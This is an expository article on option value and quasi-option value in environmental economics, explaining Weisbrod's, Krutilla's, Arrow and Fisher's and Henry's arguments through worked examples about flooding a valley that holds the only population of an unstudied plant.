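# Option value and quasi-option value: preserving species when loss is irreversible

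## Deciding about a loss that cannot be undone

Option value and quasi-option value are concepts in environmental economics for valuing keeping something available when its future usefulness is uncertain. Economists developed them largely in debates over wild land and the species that live on it. Option value, the older idea, goes back to a 1964 article by the economist Burton Weisbrod and concerns what people would pay today to keep a good available in case they come to want it. Quasi-option value concerns what might be learned by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and independently Claude Henry, showed that when a project would destroy something permanently and better information about its worth may arrive later, there can be a reason to delay that the usual comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

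In January 2018 a team led by the Guinean botanist Denise Molmou collected a small annual herb from rapids on the Mayan Kouré, a tributary of the Konkouré River in Guinea. The plant clings to rock in fast water and flowers as the river drops in the dry season. Nobody had described it before, and botanists know of no other site. A hydroelectric project had opened downstream the year before, and by November 2018 its reservoir had filled nearly to the mouth of the tributary. In *Saxicolella deniseae Cheek*, the formal description of the species, Cheek, Molmou and colleagues (2022) wrote that the rapids might already be under water, which would have destroyed the only known population. *Rare 'orchid of the falls' species declared extinct in the wild* (2022) then reported that satellite images from November 2021 showed the reservoir covering the site. The botanists were less certain than that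 headline. They hoped that surveys would find the plant elsewhere, and hardly anyone has surveyed the river.

A similar choice was still pending elsewhere in Guinea when the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew, in London, wrote its factsheet *Kambadga Falls*. According to the factsheet, a proposed dam threatens the only known site of two other river plants, though Kew rates both as possibly extinct already.

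Consider a simplified example with invented figures. A valley holds the only population of a plant that no chemist or breeder has studied. The government can leave the valley as it is, which economists call preservation, or flood it for a power station, which is a form of what they call development. After construction costs, the power station would bring a gain worth $10 million today. The plant probably has no commercial use, but there is a one in a hundred chance that it will yield a medicine that brings in $800 million twenty years from now.

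There are real cases of a species' use being discovered late. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) describe a wild perennial grass, related to corn, that was discovered in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico where development was about to begin. Farmers must plant corn every year, which in the United States at that time cost about $150 a hectare on 28 million hectares. A successful perennial hybrid might therefore save some $4 billion a year. Fisher and Krutilla call the figure highly conjectural and concede that a perennial might yield less than the best annual strains.

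### The usual calculation

An economist advising the government on the valley would normally rely on four ideas. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For example, one chance in a hundred of $800 million has an expected value of $8 million. Discounting reduces the value of sums that arrive later, because money in hand today can earn a return. At 5 percent a year, a dollar due in twenty years is worth about 38 cents now, so an expected $8 million due then is worth about $3 million. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. Flooding the valley gives up the plant's expected value of $3 million, in addition to the cost of building the dam, and preserving the valley gives up the $10 million gain from the dam. A risk-neutral decision-maker considers only expected value, and so would value a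 certain $8 million and one chance in a hundred of $800 million equally. Someone averse to risk might accept a certain $5 million instead of the gamble.

Because $10 million exceeds $3 million, the comparison favors flooding the valley. That result depends a good deal on the discount rate. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, used 9 percent for a dam in the western United States, with 8 and 10 percent as alternatives. At 9 percent, the plant's expected $8 million falls to about $1.4 million, and a benefit two generations away is worth almost nothing today.

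Risk neutrality is a less restrictive assumption than it may seem. Fisher and Krutilla point out that an analyst can measure benefits in utility, a scale of how much each result matters to the people concerned, instead of dollars. This measure already accounts for any dislike of risk, so maximising its expected value remains the right rule. The reasons for caution that remain in this setting do not depend on risk aversion.

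The weak point is that the analyst has replaced an uncertain benefit with its average, $8 million, which is not the benefit in any possible future. Either the plant yields the medicine, and flooding the valley was an enormous mistake, or it yields nothing, and flooding cost nothing. The analyst also decides today, as if the government would learn nothing more about the plant in the next ten years. Arrow and Fisher started from a similar complaint by the economist Allen Kneese, who had reviewed empirical studies of pollution damage and objected that researchers treated a matter of probabilities as though it were certain.

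The shortcut of deciding on the average outcome does little harm when a mistake can be corrected afterwards, as it can for many decisions. If a town turns a football pitch into a car park and later regrets it, the town can lay new turf. It loses the price of the turf and some seasons of play.

### What makes a step irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense because time runs in one direction, as the legal scholar Sunstein (2010) observes. He adds that irreversibility remains poorly defined, even though some statements of the precautionary principle rely on it. Fisher and Krutilla avoid this difficulty by looking at consequences. People cannot reverse a past decision, but they can often repair its effects, so it is useful to distinguish effects they can repair cheaply from those that are expensive or impossible to repair.

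A manufacturer who produces too much one month sells down the stock and produces less the next. Building too large a factory is a worse mistake, since the money is sunk and the buildings have few other uses. But Fisher and Krutilla regard most such mistakes as negligible for the economy as a whole, however much they hurt the investor. They are concerned with losses that last and that fall on everyone.

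Some losses are physically impossible to undo. Fisher and Krutilla's example is the geysers of Yellowstone National Park, which could be kept as a spectacle or used for geothermal power. If Congress keeps the park and the energy is needed later, it can still repeal the law that protects the geysers. But if power companies draw off the superheated water, the underground pressure eventually drops, the geysers stop, and no technique exists for restarting them.

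Other losses can be undone, but only with more money or time than anyone would sensibly spend. Weisbrod had already argued that these should be treated in the same way as losses that cannot be undone at all. Removing a dam's wall, for example, is easier than restoring the valley behind it. By then silt has settled over the valley floor and the banks may have slumped, so the valley that grows back is different from the one that was flooded. Old forest does return after felling, through a long succession of plant communities, but in dry or alpine country this takes centuries if it happens at all. Economists call a step irreversible both when nobody can undo it and when undoing it would take too much money or time.

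The two situations still differ in a way that matters for policy, because a prohibitive cost can come down. Fisher and Krutilla accept that growing knowledge may speed up the restoration of ordinary landscapes, especially in humid climates. They doubt that it will help much with places that people value for being original, just as a perfect copy of a painting does not satisfy someone who wanted the original.

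Extinction is the standard example because it is plainly impossible to reverse. The death of a single animal is irreversible too, but the population replaces it by breeding. For Fisher and Krutilla, the loss that matters is that of the last viable mating pair, because the genetic information needed to produce more of the species is lost with it. They compare this to losing every plan and all the know-how for building a machine, rather than losing one machine. Stored seed or frozen cells may sometimes make the loss less final, but only for species that someone collected in time. Fisher and Krutilla add that most endangered species are still undiscovered and live in tropical forests that people are clearing, so species will often disappear before anyone has asked how they might be useful.

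### Krutilla's argument of 1967

Economists came to these questions late, mainly through John Krutilla of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Banzhaf (2016) recounts in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* that Krutilla had co-written a leading study of dam projects in 1958, which treated the appeal of wilderness as something outside economic efficiency. Krutilla (1967) reversed that position in *Conservation Reconsidered*. He argued that if people care that a gorge or a species continues to exist, its loss makes them worse off, and an economist who leaves this out understates the opportunity cost of development.

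The more original part of the argument is that the value of what development yields tends to fall over time relative to the value of what it destroys. Technical progress keeps supplying substitutes for what development produces, such as another ore when one runs short or a cheaper source of power when one is expensive, but it does not produce new canyons or species. People also seem to want more access to wild places as their incomes rise. A project that looks worthwhile this year may therefore look foolish in thirty years. Krutilla added that a decision to preserve leaves later development possible, and that even people with no present interest in a place might put some value on the option. In a short magazine piece of the same year, Krutilla (1967) also warned that if officials make such decisions one at a time and follow the majority's taste each time, the unusual places will disappear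 one after another, although nobody chose to lose them all.

Fisher and colleagues applied the argument to Hells Canyon, a gorge on the Snake River where power companies wanted another dam. A conventional analysis gave the dam a benefit of $2.9 million a year. The fishing and hunting it would displace were worth roughly $895,000 a year, so the dam seemed to be worth about three times as much as preservation. Fisher and colleagues then made two corrections. First, they allowed for improvements in other power stations, which reduce a dam's benefit because that benefit is the saving over the next cheapest source of electricity. This took only 5 to 11 percent off the gross benefit, but it roughly halved the dam's net value because the alternatives were close in cost. Second, they allowed for growing demand for recreation. In the central case, the number of visits people wanted to make grew at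 first by 10 percent a year, and the amount they would pay for a given visit grew by 5 percent a year. With a discount rate of 9 percent, preservation now needed to be worth only $80,122 in its first year to equal the dam over the whole period, about one-eleventh of the $895,000 estimate.

The result is uncertain because nobody had carried out systematic demand studies for the canyon and the calculations rest on decades of projected growth. But across the combinations of assumptions that Fisher and colleagues tabulated, the threshold never rose above about $147,000. The estimated benefit of preserving the canyon was six times that, too large to justify the dam. They also left out whatever they could not price, including rare materials for scientific research.

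In their theoretical model, even a planner who foresees the future perfectly should sometimes refuse a project that current benefits justify, if the planner would soon want to reverse it and could not. Irreversibility therefore matters even without uncertainty, provided that the value of the preserved place is rising relative to the alternative. Fisher and Krutilla acknowledge that irreversibility poses no special problem where that relative value is falling.

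Krutilla's trend is also an average, so it gives less help with the unstudied plant. Fisher and Krutilla themselves say that wild places in general may grow more valuable while a particular valley does not. Chemists may find that the plant has no useful compound, or may learn to make the compound from scratch. The government cannot tell from a general trend which of these futures to expect, and the Hells Canyon calculation, which maximised expected benefits, did not address that question. Fisher and colleagues suspected that uncertainty would call for some additional allowance in favour of preservation, "a kind of risk premium, or other adjustment", but took the idea no further.

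Economists later developed two different allowances, and some, including Fisher and Krutilla, have used the name option value for both. In the older sense, option value is what a possible future use is worth to someone who is unsure of ever wanting it. Quasi-option value is what it is worth to be able to decide later, with better knowledge.

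## Option value: paying to keep a possible future use available

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, introduced option value, the older of the two allowances, by arguing that some goods serve people who never buy them. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, recount his main example. A private owner runs a park with a unique attraction, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park in California, and charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay. The revenue still does not cover the costs. The usual reasoning is that the owner should close the park, because the visits are worth less than they cost to provide.

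Weisbrod objected that the owner cannot charge people who have not visited but might. Some of them would pay to keep the chance of a visit, even though many will never go, but they have that chance for free while the park stays open. The park should close if its costs exceed its revenue plus the amount these people would pay. Otherwise, closing it is a mistake, and a public subsidy may be justified.

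Weisbrod thought that every good has some demand of this kind, but that it is significant only if people buy the good rarely, are unsure whether they will buy it at all, and cannot store it, and if restarting its supply would be very expensive. The economist Millard Long added in 1967 that there must be no good substitute. Reiling and Anderson agree, noting that all of Weisbrod's examples, which also included hospitals and city transport, lack one. A plant that grows in a single set of rapids would meet all these conditions.

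Krashinsky (1987) identified a flaw in the park story. If the owner charges each visitor the full worth of the visit, a visitor gains nothing by going, so nobody should pay in advance for the right to go. Weisbrod's argument holds only if the owner cannot tailor the price to each visitor, which real park owners cannot do.

### Option price and expected surplus

Economists then disputed whether they had already counted this money under another name. A visitor's surplus is the most she would pay for a visit, less what she does pay. For someone who may or may not want to visit, the expected surplus is the expected value of that amount. Long thought option value was just this expected surplus, "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Cotton Lindsay replied that it was more like an insurance premium, because people would be paying to avoid the risk of finding the park closed.

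Later writers defined the two ideas separately. Option price is the most a person would pay now to keep the good available. She pays the same amount whether or not she later wants it. More exactly, paying the option price and keeping the good gives her the same expected utility as paying nothing and losing the good. Option value is option price minus expected surplus.

Cicchetti and Freeman (1971), in *Option Demand and Consumer Surplus*, concluded that anyone who is averse to risk and unsure of wanting to visit a park would pay more than her expected surplus to keep the option open. They were answering Derek Byerlee, who had argued that a cautious person might offer less, since she could buy the option and never use it. Cicchetti and Freeman replied that she could also regret saving the money if she later wanted to visit and the park was gone. They warned that where many people each have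 a small chance of visiting, an analyst who ignores this premium will significantly understate the benefits.

In 1972 Richard Schmalensee showed that option value can be positive or negative, even for risk-averse people. This contradicted the earlier conclusion, which implied that standard studies were always biased against preservation.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman is equally likely to want to visit the park next year or to have no interest in it. Access is worth 100 to her if she wants to go and nothing if she does not, so her expected surplus is 50. The option price depends on how much a unit of money matters to her in each case. Write *a* for its importance if she wants to visit and *b* for its importance if she does not, and treat both as fixed over the sums involved. If she pays a sure amount *P*, she comes out ahead by 100 − *P* if she wants to visit and loses *P* if she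 does not. The most she will pay is the amount at which the two balance:

½ × *a* × (100 − *P*) = ½ × *b* × *P*, so *P* = 100*a* / (*a* + *b*)

| A unit of money matters | Option price | Net gain if she wants to visit | Loss if she does not | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equally in both cases | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| twice as much if she wants to visit | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | +16.7 |
| twice as much if she does not | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | −16.7 |

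The sign changes because she makes the sure payment in both cases but gets the benefit in only one. Suppose she would go to the park only if she were out of work and could afford no other holiday. Access then comes when money is scarce, like an insurance payout, so she will pay more than the average benefit for it. Now suppose she would go only if her business did well, and would otherwise be at home and short of cash. The payment then hurts most when she gets nothing for it, so she offers less than 50.

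Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, identified two assumptions that made Cicchetti and Freeman's option value always positive. They assumed that a person who wants to visit and can do so is exactly as well off as she would be with the same income and no wish to visit, which Reiling and Anderson call a leap of faith. They also assumed, without stating it, that her income is the same in both cases. Together these assumptions mean that a unit of money matters equally to her whether or not she wants to go, provided that the park is open. Only a closed park can then make her worse off, and the option insures her completely against that. Anderson comments that few real investments guarantee anyone a fixed level of well-being.

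The table leaves out one effect of risk aversion: each further unit a person pays hurts more than the last. Anderson's derivation includes this effect and implies that the option price is at least as high as the weighted average in the formula, if *a* and *b* measure the importance of money after she has paid. Option value therefore cannot be negative when *a* and *b* are equal. When money matters more to her if she stays at home, the two effects work in opposite directions, and the sign of option value depends on their relative sizes.

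The medicine that the plant in the flooded valley might have yielded raises the same difficulty. A patient who needs it may have lost her wages, so each extra dollar matters more to her, or she may be too ill to benefit much from anything else money buys. Kenneth Arrow made the general point in a 1974 paper on insurance that the worth of extra income depends on a person's situation as well as on the amount. Option value can also apply to development. Reiling and Anderson observe that if people may attach an option value to a valley, they may also attach one to the electricity from the dam.

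### Which measure to use

Schmalensee concluded that, since nobody knows the sign of option value, analysts should use expected surplus and accept that it will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Peter Bohm agreed about the sign in 1975 but preferred option price, because analysts cannot compute expected surplus without knowing how likely each person is to want the good. They can at least ask people in a survey what they would pay today.

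Daniel Graham gave a more general answer in 1981 and restated it in a 1984 reply to critics. An individual would accept many payment schedules for the same project, and the sure payment is only one of them. Graham's *Cost-Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty* gives the example of paying for Yellowstone National Park through a mix of taxes and entrance charges, so that people pay more if they visit. Charging farmers for water from a dam likewise means they pay more in dry years, when they use more.

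The form of payment can decide whether a project is worthwhile. Imagine a thousand people like the woman in the last row of the table, each with an independent half chance of wanting to visit, and a park that costs 40,000 to keep open. A flat tax would take 40 from everyone, which is more than their option price of 33.3, so they would all rather let the park close. But about 500 will want to visit, and an entrance fee of 80 would raise roughly 40,000. Each visitor would still be 20 better off after paying the fee, and the others would pay nothing.

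The fee works because the risks are individual and largely cancel out across a large group. If all thousand people wanted to visit in the same years and nobody came in the others, the fee would raise either 80,000 or nothing, while the cost would stay at 40,000. The same people would have to cover the shortfall in the empty years, and if they were all alike, each would end up paying 40 every year. Graham therefore holds that option price is exactly the right measure when people are similar, they share the risk and the cost is certain. Expected value is appropriate only when the risks are individual. The loss of a species is often closer to the shared case, because the species would turn out to be useful or useless for everyone at once.

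A person might agree to pay more than her option price if she could buy fair insurance against every outcome, because she could then turn a sure payment into whatever payment schedule suited her best. Smith, Desvousges and Freeman (1985) explain in *Valuing Changes in Hazardous Waste Risks* that private insurance of this kind cannot exist for an ecological loss that hits everyone at once. If the government also cannot vary its charges with the outcome, option price is the most it can collect without leaving people worse off.

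In 1982, Richard Bishop looked for a case in which the sign of option value would be certain. He considered someone who knows she will want the good but does not know whether it will be available, which removes the need to compare wanting to visit with not wanting to. If her payment guarantees that the park stays open, she ends up in the same position whether or not it would otherwise have closed, and a risk-averse person will pay a premium for that. Graham-Tomasi (1985) reports in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value* that Myrick Freeman, who co-wrote the 1971 proof, then found the sign uncertain in the other cases of doubtful supply. Many conservation projects only improve a species' odds of survival, so the people who pay for them may still lose the species.

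Graham-Tomasi points out that knowing whether option value is positive or negative would be useful even to someone who cares only about option price. Surveys of option price are expensive, while analysts can often estimate surplus from what visitors already do. If option value were always positive, any project that passed a test on expected surplus would also pass one on option price, so no survey would be needed. A project that failed the test on expected surplus could still pass or fail on option price.

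### Why economists stopped adding it

Smith and colleagues describe option value as the difference between two measures of the same benefit, option price and expected surplus. Option price measures the benefit before anyone knows how things will turn out. Expected surplus is the average, over the possible outcomes, of what people would pay once they know the outcome. An analyst who has the option price doesn't need to add option value, and one who has only the expected surplus would have to find the option price to calculate it.

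Conservation studies also list two values that need separate attention because they do not depend on the person ever using the good. Existence value is what someone would pay just to know that a species or place continues to exist. Bequest value is what someone would pay so that heirs or later generations can have it.

Researchers had difficulty isolating option value in surveys. Smith and colleagues counted four attempts by the mid-1980s to measure option price and option value, all by asking people directly. They also criticised a survey that asked respondents to divide the total they would pay between use value and option value without guidance on what to assume.

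Another objection was that risk aversion should not be counted at all. Arrow and Robert Lind had argued in 1970 that when a government spreads a project's gains and costs over a large population, each person bears so little of the risk that the state can ignore it. Schmalensee replied that the benefits of a public project usually go to only a fraction of the population. Parks fit that description. Reiling and Anderson considered the matter unresolved, but they doubted that anyone could measure the sign and size of option value and advised against adjusting for it. In 1987 the journal *Land Economics* published an article called *Requiem for Option Value*. The textbook chapter *Option Price and Option Value* (2017) reports that economists now generally regard option price as the correct measure in theory, but that analysts almost always use expected surplus in practice.

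Weisbrod was still right that counting only present visitors leaves out people who might visit later. Someone with a one in fifty chance of visiting has an expected surplus and an option price, so a study that omits thousands of such people will undervalue the park. Including them in the main estimate of benefits corrects this without a separate premium.

The term "option value" has remained in use longer than the original concept, partly because "keeping options open" describes well what conservationists want to do. As early as 1980, Reiling and Anderson complained that writers confused Weisbrod's idea with the newer one about irreversible decisions, which some called the "true" option value. The later review *Option Value* uses the term for Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies it to uncertainty about what people will want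 in future, and finds that under certain conditions the effect is the same as lowering the discount rate. Readers who see "the option value of biodiversity" therefore have to check which meaning the writer intends. Option value in Weisbrod's sense, as later economists defined it, is zero for someone who is indifferent to risk and to whom money matters equally in every case, but that person may still have good reason to wait before flooding the valley.

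## Quasi-option value: the argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry

Suppose the government expects chemists to finish studying the plant in the valley some years from now. If it floods the valley today, their findings will come too late to affect its decision. Waiting lets it keep the valley if the plant proves valuable and flood it otherwise. Quasi-option value is the gain from being able to act on later findings, given that the government has not taken the irreversible step now. Arrow and Fisher chose the name to distinguish the idea from the older concept of option value. Henry called its practical consequence, that expecting to learn more makes an irreversible step less attractive today, the irreversibility effect.

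### The premises

The argument holds only if development is irreversible, so that a valley flooded today stays under water, while the government can still flood a valley it has left alone. The later benefits must also be uncertain, and the government must learn something about them before the second decision, because a government that will be just as unsure in ten years gains nothing by putting off the choice. The OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn as separate requirements. Finally, the government must not lose the chance to build the dam by waiting.

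Fisher and Krutilla add a condition, which they call very important, that the government must learn as much by leaving the valley alone as by developing it. This is passive learning, which comes with time whether or not the valley is developed. They consider it realistic for species, since chemists find out what a plant is good for by studying it, which does not require flooding its habitat. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, concede that research costs money and does not happen by itself, but they point out that the decision to do it is separate from the decision to build the dam. They do not extend their conclusions to cases like offshore oil, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil worth extracting.

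### The two-period model

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the model in its simplest form. A planner decides whether to develop a tract of land in each of two periods. The variable *d*₁ equals 1 if the planner develops it in the first period and 0 if not, and *d*₂ is defined in the same way for the second. If *d*₁ = 1, then *d*₂ must be 0, because nothing is left to develop.

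The planner knows the first-period benefit from the land, *B*₁(*d*₁). The second-period benefit, *B*₂(*d*₁ + *d*₂, *θ*), also depends on *θ* (theta), which represents what the planner does not yet know, such as whether the plant contains a useful compound. *B*₂(1, *θ*) is the second-period benefit of developed land, whichever period the planner developed it in, and *B*₂(0, *θ*) is that of preserved land. E[ ] means the expected value of the expression in brackets, and max{ } means the larger of two amounts.

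Developing now is worth

*B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, *θ*)]

This sum is the same whether or not the planner learns anything, because there is no second decision to make.

The value of waiting depends on how the planner will make the later choice. A planner who will know *θ* by then can pick the better use in each case, so waiting is worth

*B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, *θ*), *B*₂(1, *θ*)}]

A planner who will learn nothing, or who does not take the coming knowledge into account, has to pick one use for all cases by comparing averages. Waiting then seems to be worth only

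*B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, *θ*)], E[*B*₂(1, *θ*)]}

The two expressions contain the same quantities but differ in when the planner averages them. With learning, the planner chooses the better use in each case and then averages the results, while without learning, the planner averages each use across the cases and then chooses the better one. Quasi-option value is the amount with learning minus the amount without it. Fisher remarks that relying on averages when better information is coming may seem irrational, but that generations of analysts, including Fisher, have done it.

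### The valley in round figures

An invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars and no discounting, shows how much the order can matter. If the government develops the valley now, it gets 10 now and 40 later. If it preserves the valley, it gets nothing now, but there is a probability of 0.3 that the plant later yields a medicine worth 100. Otherwise the plant is worth nothing, and the government develops the valley then and gets 40.

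An analyst who relies on averages values a preserved valley at 0.3 × 100 = 30 in the second period. That is less than 40, so the analyst expects the government to flood the valley then anyway. Waiting would only give up the early 10, reducing the total from 50 to 40, so the analyst recommends flooding the valley at once.

An analyst who expects the government to know about the plant by the second period gets a different answer. The government will keep the valley and gain 100 in three cases out of ten, and flood it and gain 40 in the other seven. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58, which is more than 50. Quasi-option value is 58 − 40 = 18, and here it reverses the decision.

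Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, works through a similar case with two possible outcomes and interprets the correction as the chance that the government would regret having developed, multiplied by how much it would then have lost. In the valley, that is 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 18. By waiting, the government gives up the early gain of 10, so it gains a net 8, the difference between 58 and 50.

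The case for waiting holds even though the news about the plant will probably be disappointing, because after bad news the government can still build the dam and has lost only the early gain. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, similarly concludes that the mere prospect of better research on the value of tropical forests should lead to more conservation today, even though the research may show that they are worth less than people now believe.

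A positive quasi-option value does not always make waiting the better choice. If the probability of a medicine is only 0.1, waiting with knowledge is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. Quasi-option value is still positive, at 6, but developing now is worth 50, so the government should develop now. The break-even probability is one in six, where the expected gain from being able to choose later equals the 10 that the government gives up by waiting.

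| Probability that the plant is useful | Develop now | Wait, using averages | Wait, with knowledge | Quasi-option value | Best choice using averages | Best choice with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 40 | 46 | 6 | develop | develop |
| 0.3 | 50 | 40 | 58 | 18 | develop | wait |
| 0.4 | 50 | 40 | 64 | 24 | develop | wait |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 76 | 16 | wait | wait |
| 0.9 | 50 | 90 | 94 | 4 | wait | wait |

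Learning changes the decision only when the probability lies between one in six and one in two. Below that range the government should flood the valley whether or not it will learn more, and above it waiting is better on average even without learning. Quasi-option value is highest at 0.4, where a preserved valley would be worth 40 on average, the same as a flooded one. Knowledge helps most there because a government without it would have no reason to prefer either choice in the second period. At higher probabilities a government without that knowledge would keep the valley, and knowledge would prevent it from doing so for a worthless plant.

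Economists have sometimes confused quasi-option value with the overall advantage of waiting. Myrick Freeman suggested in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive, and Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had calculated the net benefit of preservation instead. The two have opposite signs in the first row of the table, where quasi-option value is 6 but waiting leaves the government 4 worse off than developing now.

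The average value of the plant is also a poor guide to the size of the correction. Here are four plants that are all worth 30 on average:

| What the plant may be worth | Wait, using averages | Wait, with knowledge | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for certain | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 with probability 0.6, otherwise nothing | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| 100 with probability 0.3, otherwise nothing | 40 | 58 | 18 |
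| 1,000 with probability 0.03, otherwise nothing | 40 | 68.8 | 28.8 |

An analyst who uses averages would treat these plants alike and recommend flooding the valley in every case. But the last plant gives the strongest reason to wait, although it is the least likely to be useful. If it proves useless, the government can still build the dam and gain 40, and if it proves useful, the government gains the full 1,000.

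With discounting, the decision can depend on how long the knowledge takes to arrive. Fisher and Krutilla note that the second-period figures can be read as present values, which leaves the argument unchanged. Suppose instead that the 100 and the 40 are sums due when the knowledge arrives, while the early gain remains 10. At 5 percent a year, the advantage of 18 is worth less than 10 today if the chemists need more than about twelve years, and the government should then flood the valley now. At 9 percent, the rate used for Hells Canyon, the threshold is less than seven years.

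### Why learning never lowers the value of waiting

In every possible case, a planner who picks the better use after learning *θ* does at least as well as one who committed beforehand to either preservation or development. The same is therefore true on average, so E[max{*B*₂(0, *θ*), *B*₂(1, *θ*)}] is at least as large as the larger of E[*B*₂(0, *θ*)] and E[*B*₂(1, *θ*)]. Free knowledge cannot make the planner worse off, because the planner can always disregard it and choose the use that is better on average.

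Fisher reaches the same conclusion from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about convex functions, whose graphs never bend downward. For such a function, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average input.

For the valley, a graph can show the government's best second-period result against the value of the plant. The line is flat at 40 while the plant is worth less than 40, because the government would build the dam, and slopes upward after that, because the government would keep the plant. Its height is 40 when the plant is worth 0 and 100 when the plant is worth 100, and the probability-weighted average of these two heights is 58. At the plant's average value of 30, the line is only 40 high. The quasi-option value is the difference, 18.

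Quasi-option value is zero if one use is at least as good as the other whatever the government learns. Suppose the medicine could never be worth more than 35. The government would be uncertain about the plant's value and would learn it later, but it would build the dam in any case. Graham-Tomasi's 1985 paper states that the prospect of learning affects today's decision only if the government might discover that developing was a mistake.

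Learning can raise the value of waiting but cannot lower it, and it does not change the value of developing now. It can therefore turn a decision to develop into a decision to wait, as it did at a probability of 0.3, but under these premises it can never do the reverse.

### What Arrow and Fisher proved

Arrow and Fisher proved this result for a stretch of wild land in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They presented the correction as a reduction in the net benefits of development. In the example, this means subtracting 18 from the 50 that development seems to be worth. That leaves 32, compared with 40 for waiting when both are calculated from averages, so waiting is ahead by 8, as before. Fisher and Hanemann call the correction a "shadow tax" on development, which the analyst deducts on paper although nobody pays it. Fisher and Krutilla call it a subsidy to preservation. With either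 adjustment, an analyst who works with averages reaches the right comparison.

The result still allows an irreversible project if its early gain is large enough. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a project, which "are then balanced against costs in the usual way". If flooding the valley at once brought 25 instead of 10, the dam would be worth 65 in total, and the government should build it even though it might later regret losing the plant.

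Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, restate the problem using a forest. A risk-neutral owner can sell the timber now at one price, sell it later at another, or leave the trees standing for an ecological value that is still uncertain. Nobody can replant the forest once it is cut. If the timber brings 50 now or 40 later, and the standing forest turns out to be worth either 100 or nothing, the arithmetic is the same as for the valley.

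Arrow and Fisher also assumed that benefits are proportional to the area developed. This makes the choice all or nothing, because if the first hectare is worth developing, so is the last. Fisher and Krutilla relaxed this assumption by dividing the land into parts that differ in how suitable they are for development. If the land has three parts, each with the same later prospects as the valley in the example, the early gains from developing them might be 25, 10 and 5. A planner who considered only average outcomes would develop all three at once, since waiting would seem to bring nothing to make up for the lost early gain. When the planner takes learning into account, waiting is worth an extra 18 on each part, so the planner would develop only the part with the early gain of 25.

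This reasoning assumes that the parts are independent, which Fisher and Krutilla admit is less plausible than the division itself. If the same plant grew in all three parts, for instance, preserving one might be enough to keep the medicine available, so the planner could not value each part separately.

Graham-Tomasi's 1985 paper extends the result to land that the planner can develop hectare by hectare, with each further hectare worth less than the one before. Without learning, the planner keeps developing until the next hectare would bring no net gain. With learning, the planner must also count the expected loss from later wanting each hectare back. The last few hectares were barely worth developing, so this expected loss rules them out, and the planner stops earlier. The proof relies on particular assumptions about benefits, and Michael Hanemann had already shown that the result can fail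 without such assumptions when partial development is possible.

### Henry and the ring road around Paris

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a choice between preserving public forests and destroying them to make room for a planned ring road around Paris. He treated a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduces the choices available later.

Henry proved that if planners replace uncertain quantities with their expected values, they will take irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are risk-neutral. In the table for the valley, a planner who uses averages floods it at every probability between one in six and one in two, whereas a planner using a better-informed calculation would spare it for the time being. He also tried to assess how large the effect is in practice.

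A second article from the same year, Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), called the gain from waiting an option value, the term economists were already using for Weisbrod's idea.

The irreversibility effect also holds when the knowledge expected later is better but still imperfect. Salanié and Treich define more precise information as information that any decision-maker would prefer, whatever the decision. They explain that in problems like those of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, the prospect of more precise information leads to a smaller irreversible step today.

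Suppose the chemists' test detects the useful compound only half the time when it is present, and never reports it when it is absent. With the original probability of 0.3, the test has a 0.15 chance of a positive result, after which the government keeps the valley and gains 100. A negative result lowers the probability that the plant is useful to about 0.18, so the government builds the dam and gains 40. Waiting is now worth 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 40 = 49. Quasi-option value has halved to 9, and developing at once is slightly better. If the test detected the compound more than five times in nine when it was present, waiting would be better again.

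Some evidence suggests that people respond to the prospect of information in this way. In the laboratory study *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, subjects made an initial portfolio choice that affected how freely they could invest later. When they expected more information before the later choice, they chose a less irreversible position, as Henry's result predicts. The experiment concerned investments with stated rules, so it gives little indication of how a government would decide about a forest or a dam.

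### Why the result does not depend on risk aversion

Because the government in the example is risk-neutral, the older option value would be zero if money mattered equally in every case. Quasi-option value is still 18, so Arrow and Lind's argument about spreading risk over a large population is no objection to it.

Jensen's inequality also appears in the theory of risk aversion, where the curve describes a person's tastes. An extra dollar means less to her the richer she is, so she dislikes a wide spread of results. In the valley example, the curve comes from the government's ability to choose between two uses. A wider spread helps the government because it can take the good results and build the dam to avoid the bad ones. The same proof applies if the analyst measures benefits in utility instead of money, so quasi-option value still cannot be negative, though its size may change.

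Risk aversion can even count against waiting. If the government floods the valley now, it gets 50 for certain. If it waits, it has a 0.3 chance of 100 and a 0.7 chance of 40. A risk-neutral government would wait, but one that cared only about the worst possible result would flood the valley at once.

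## What quasi-option value measures and how to count it

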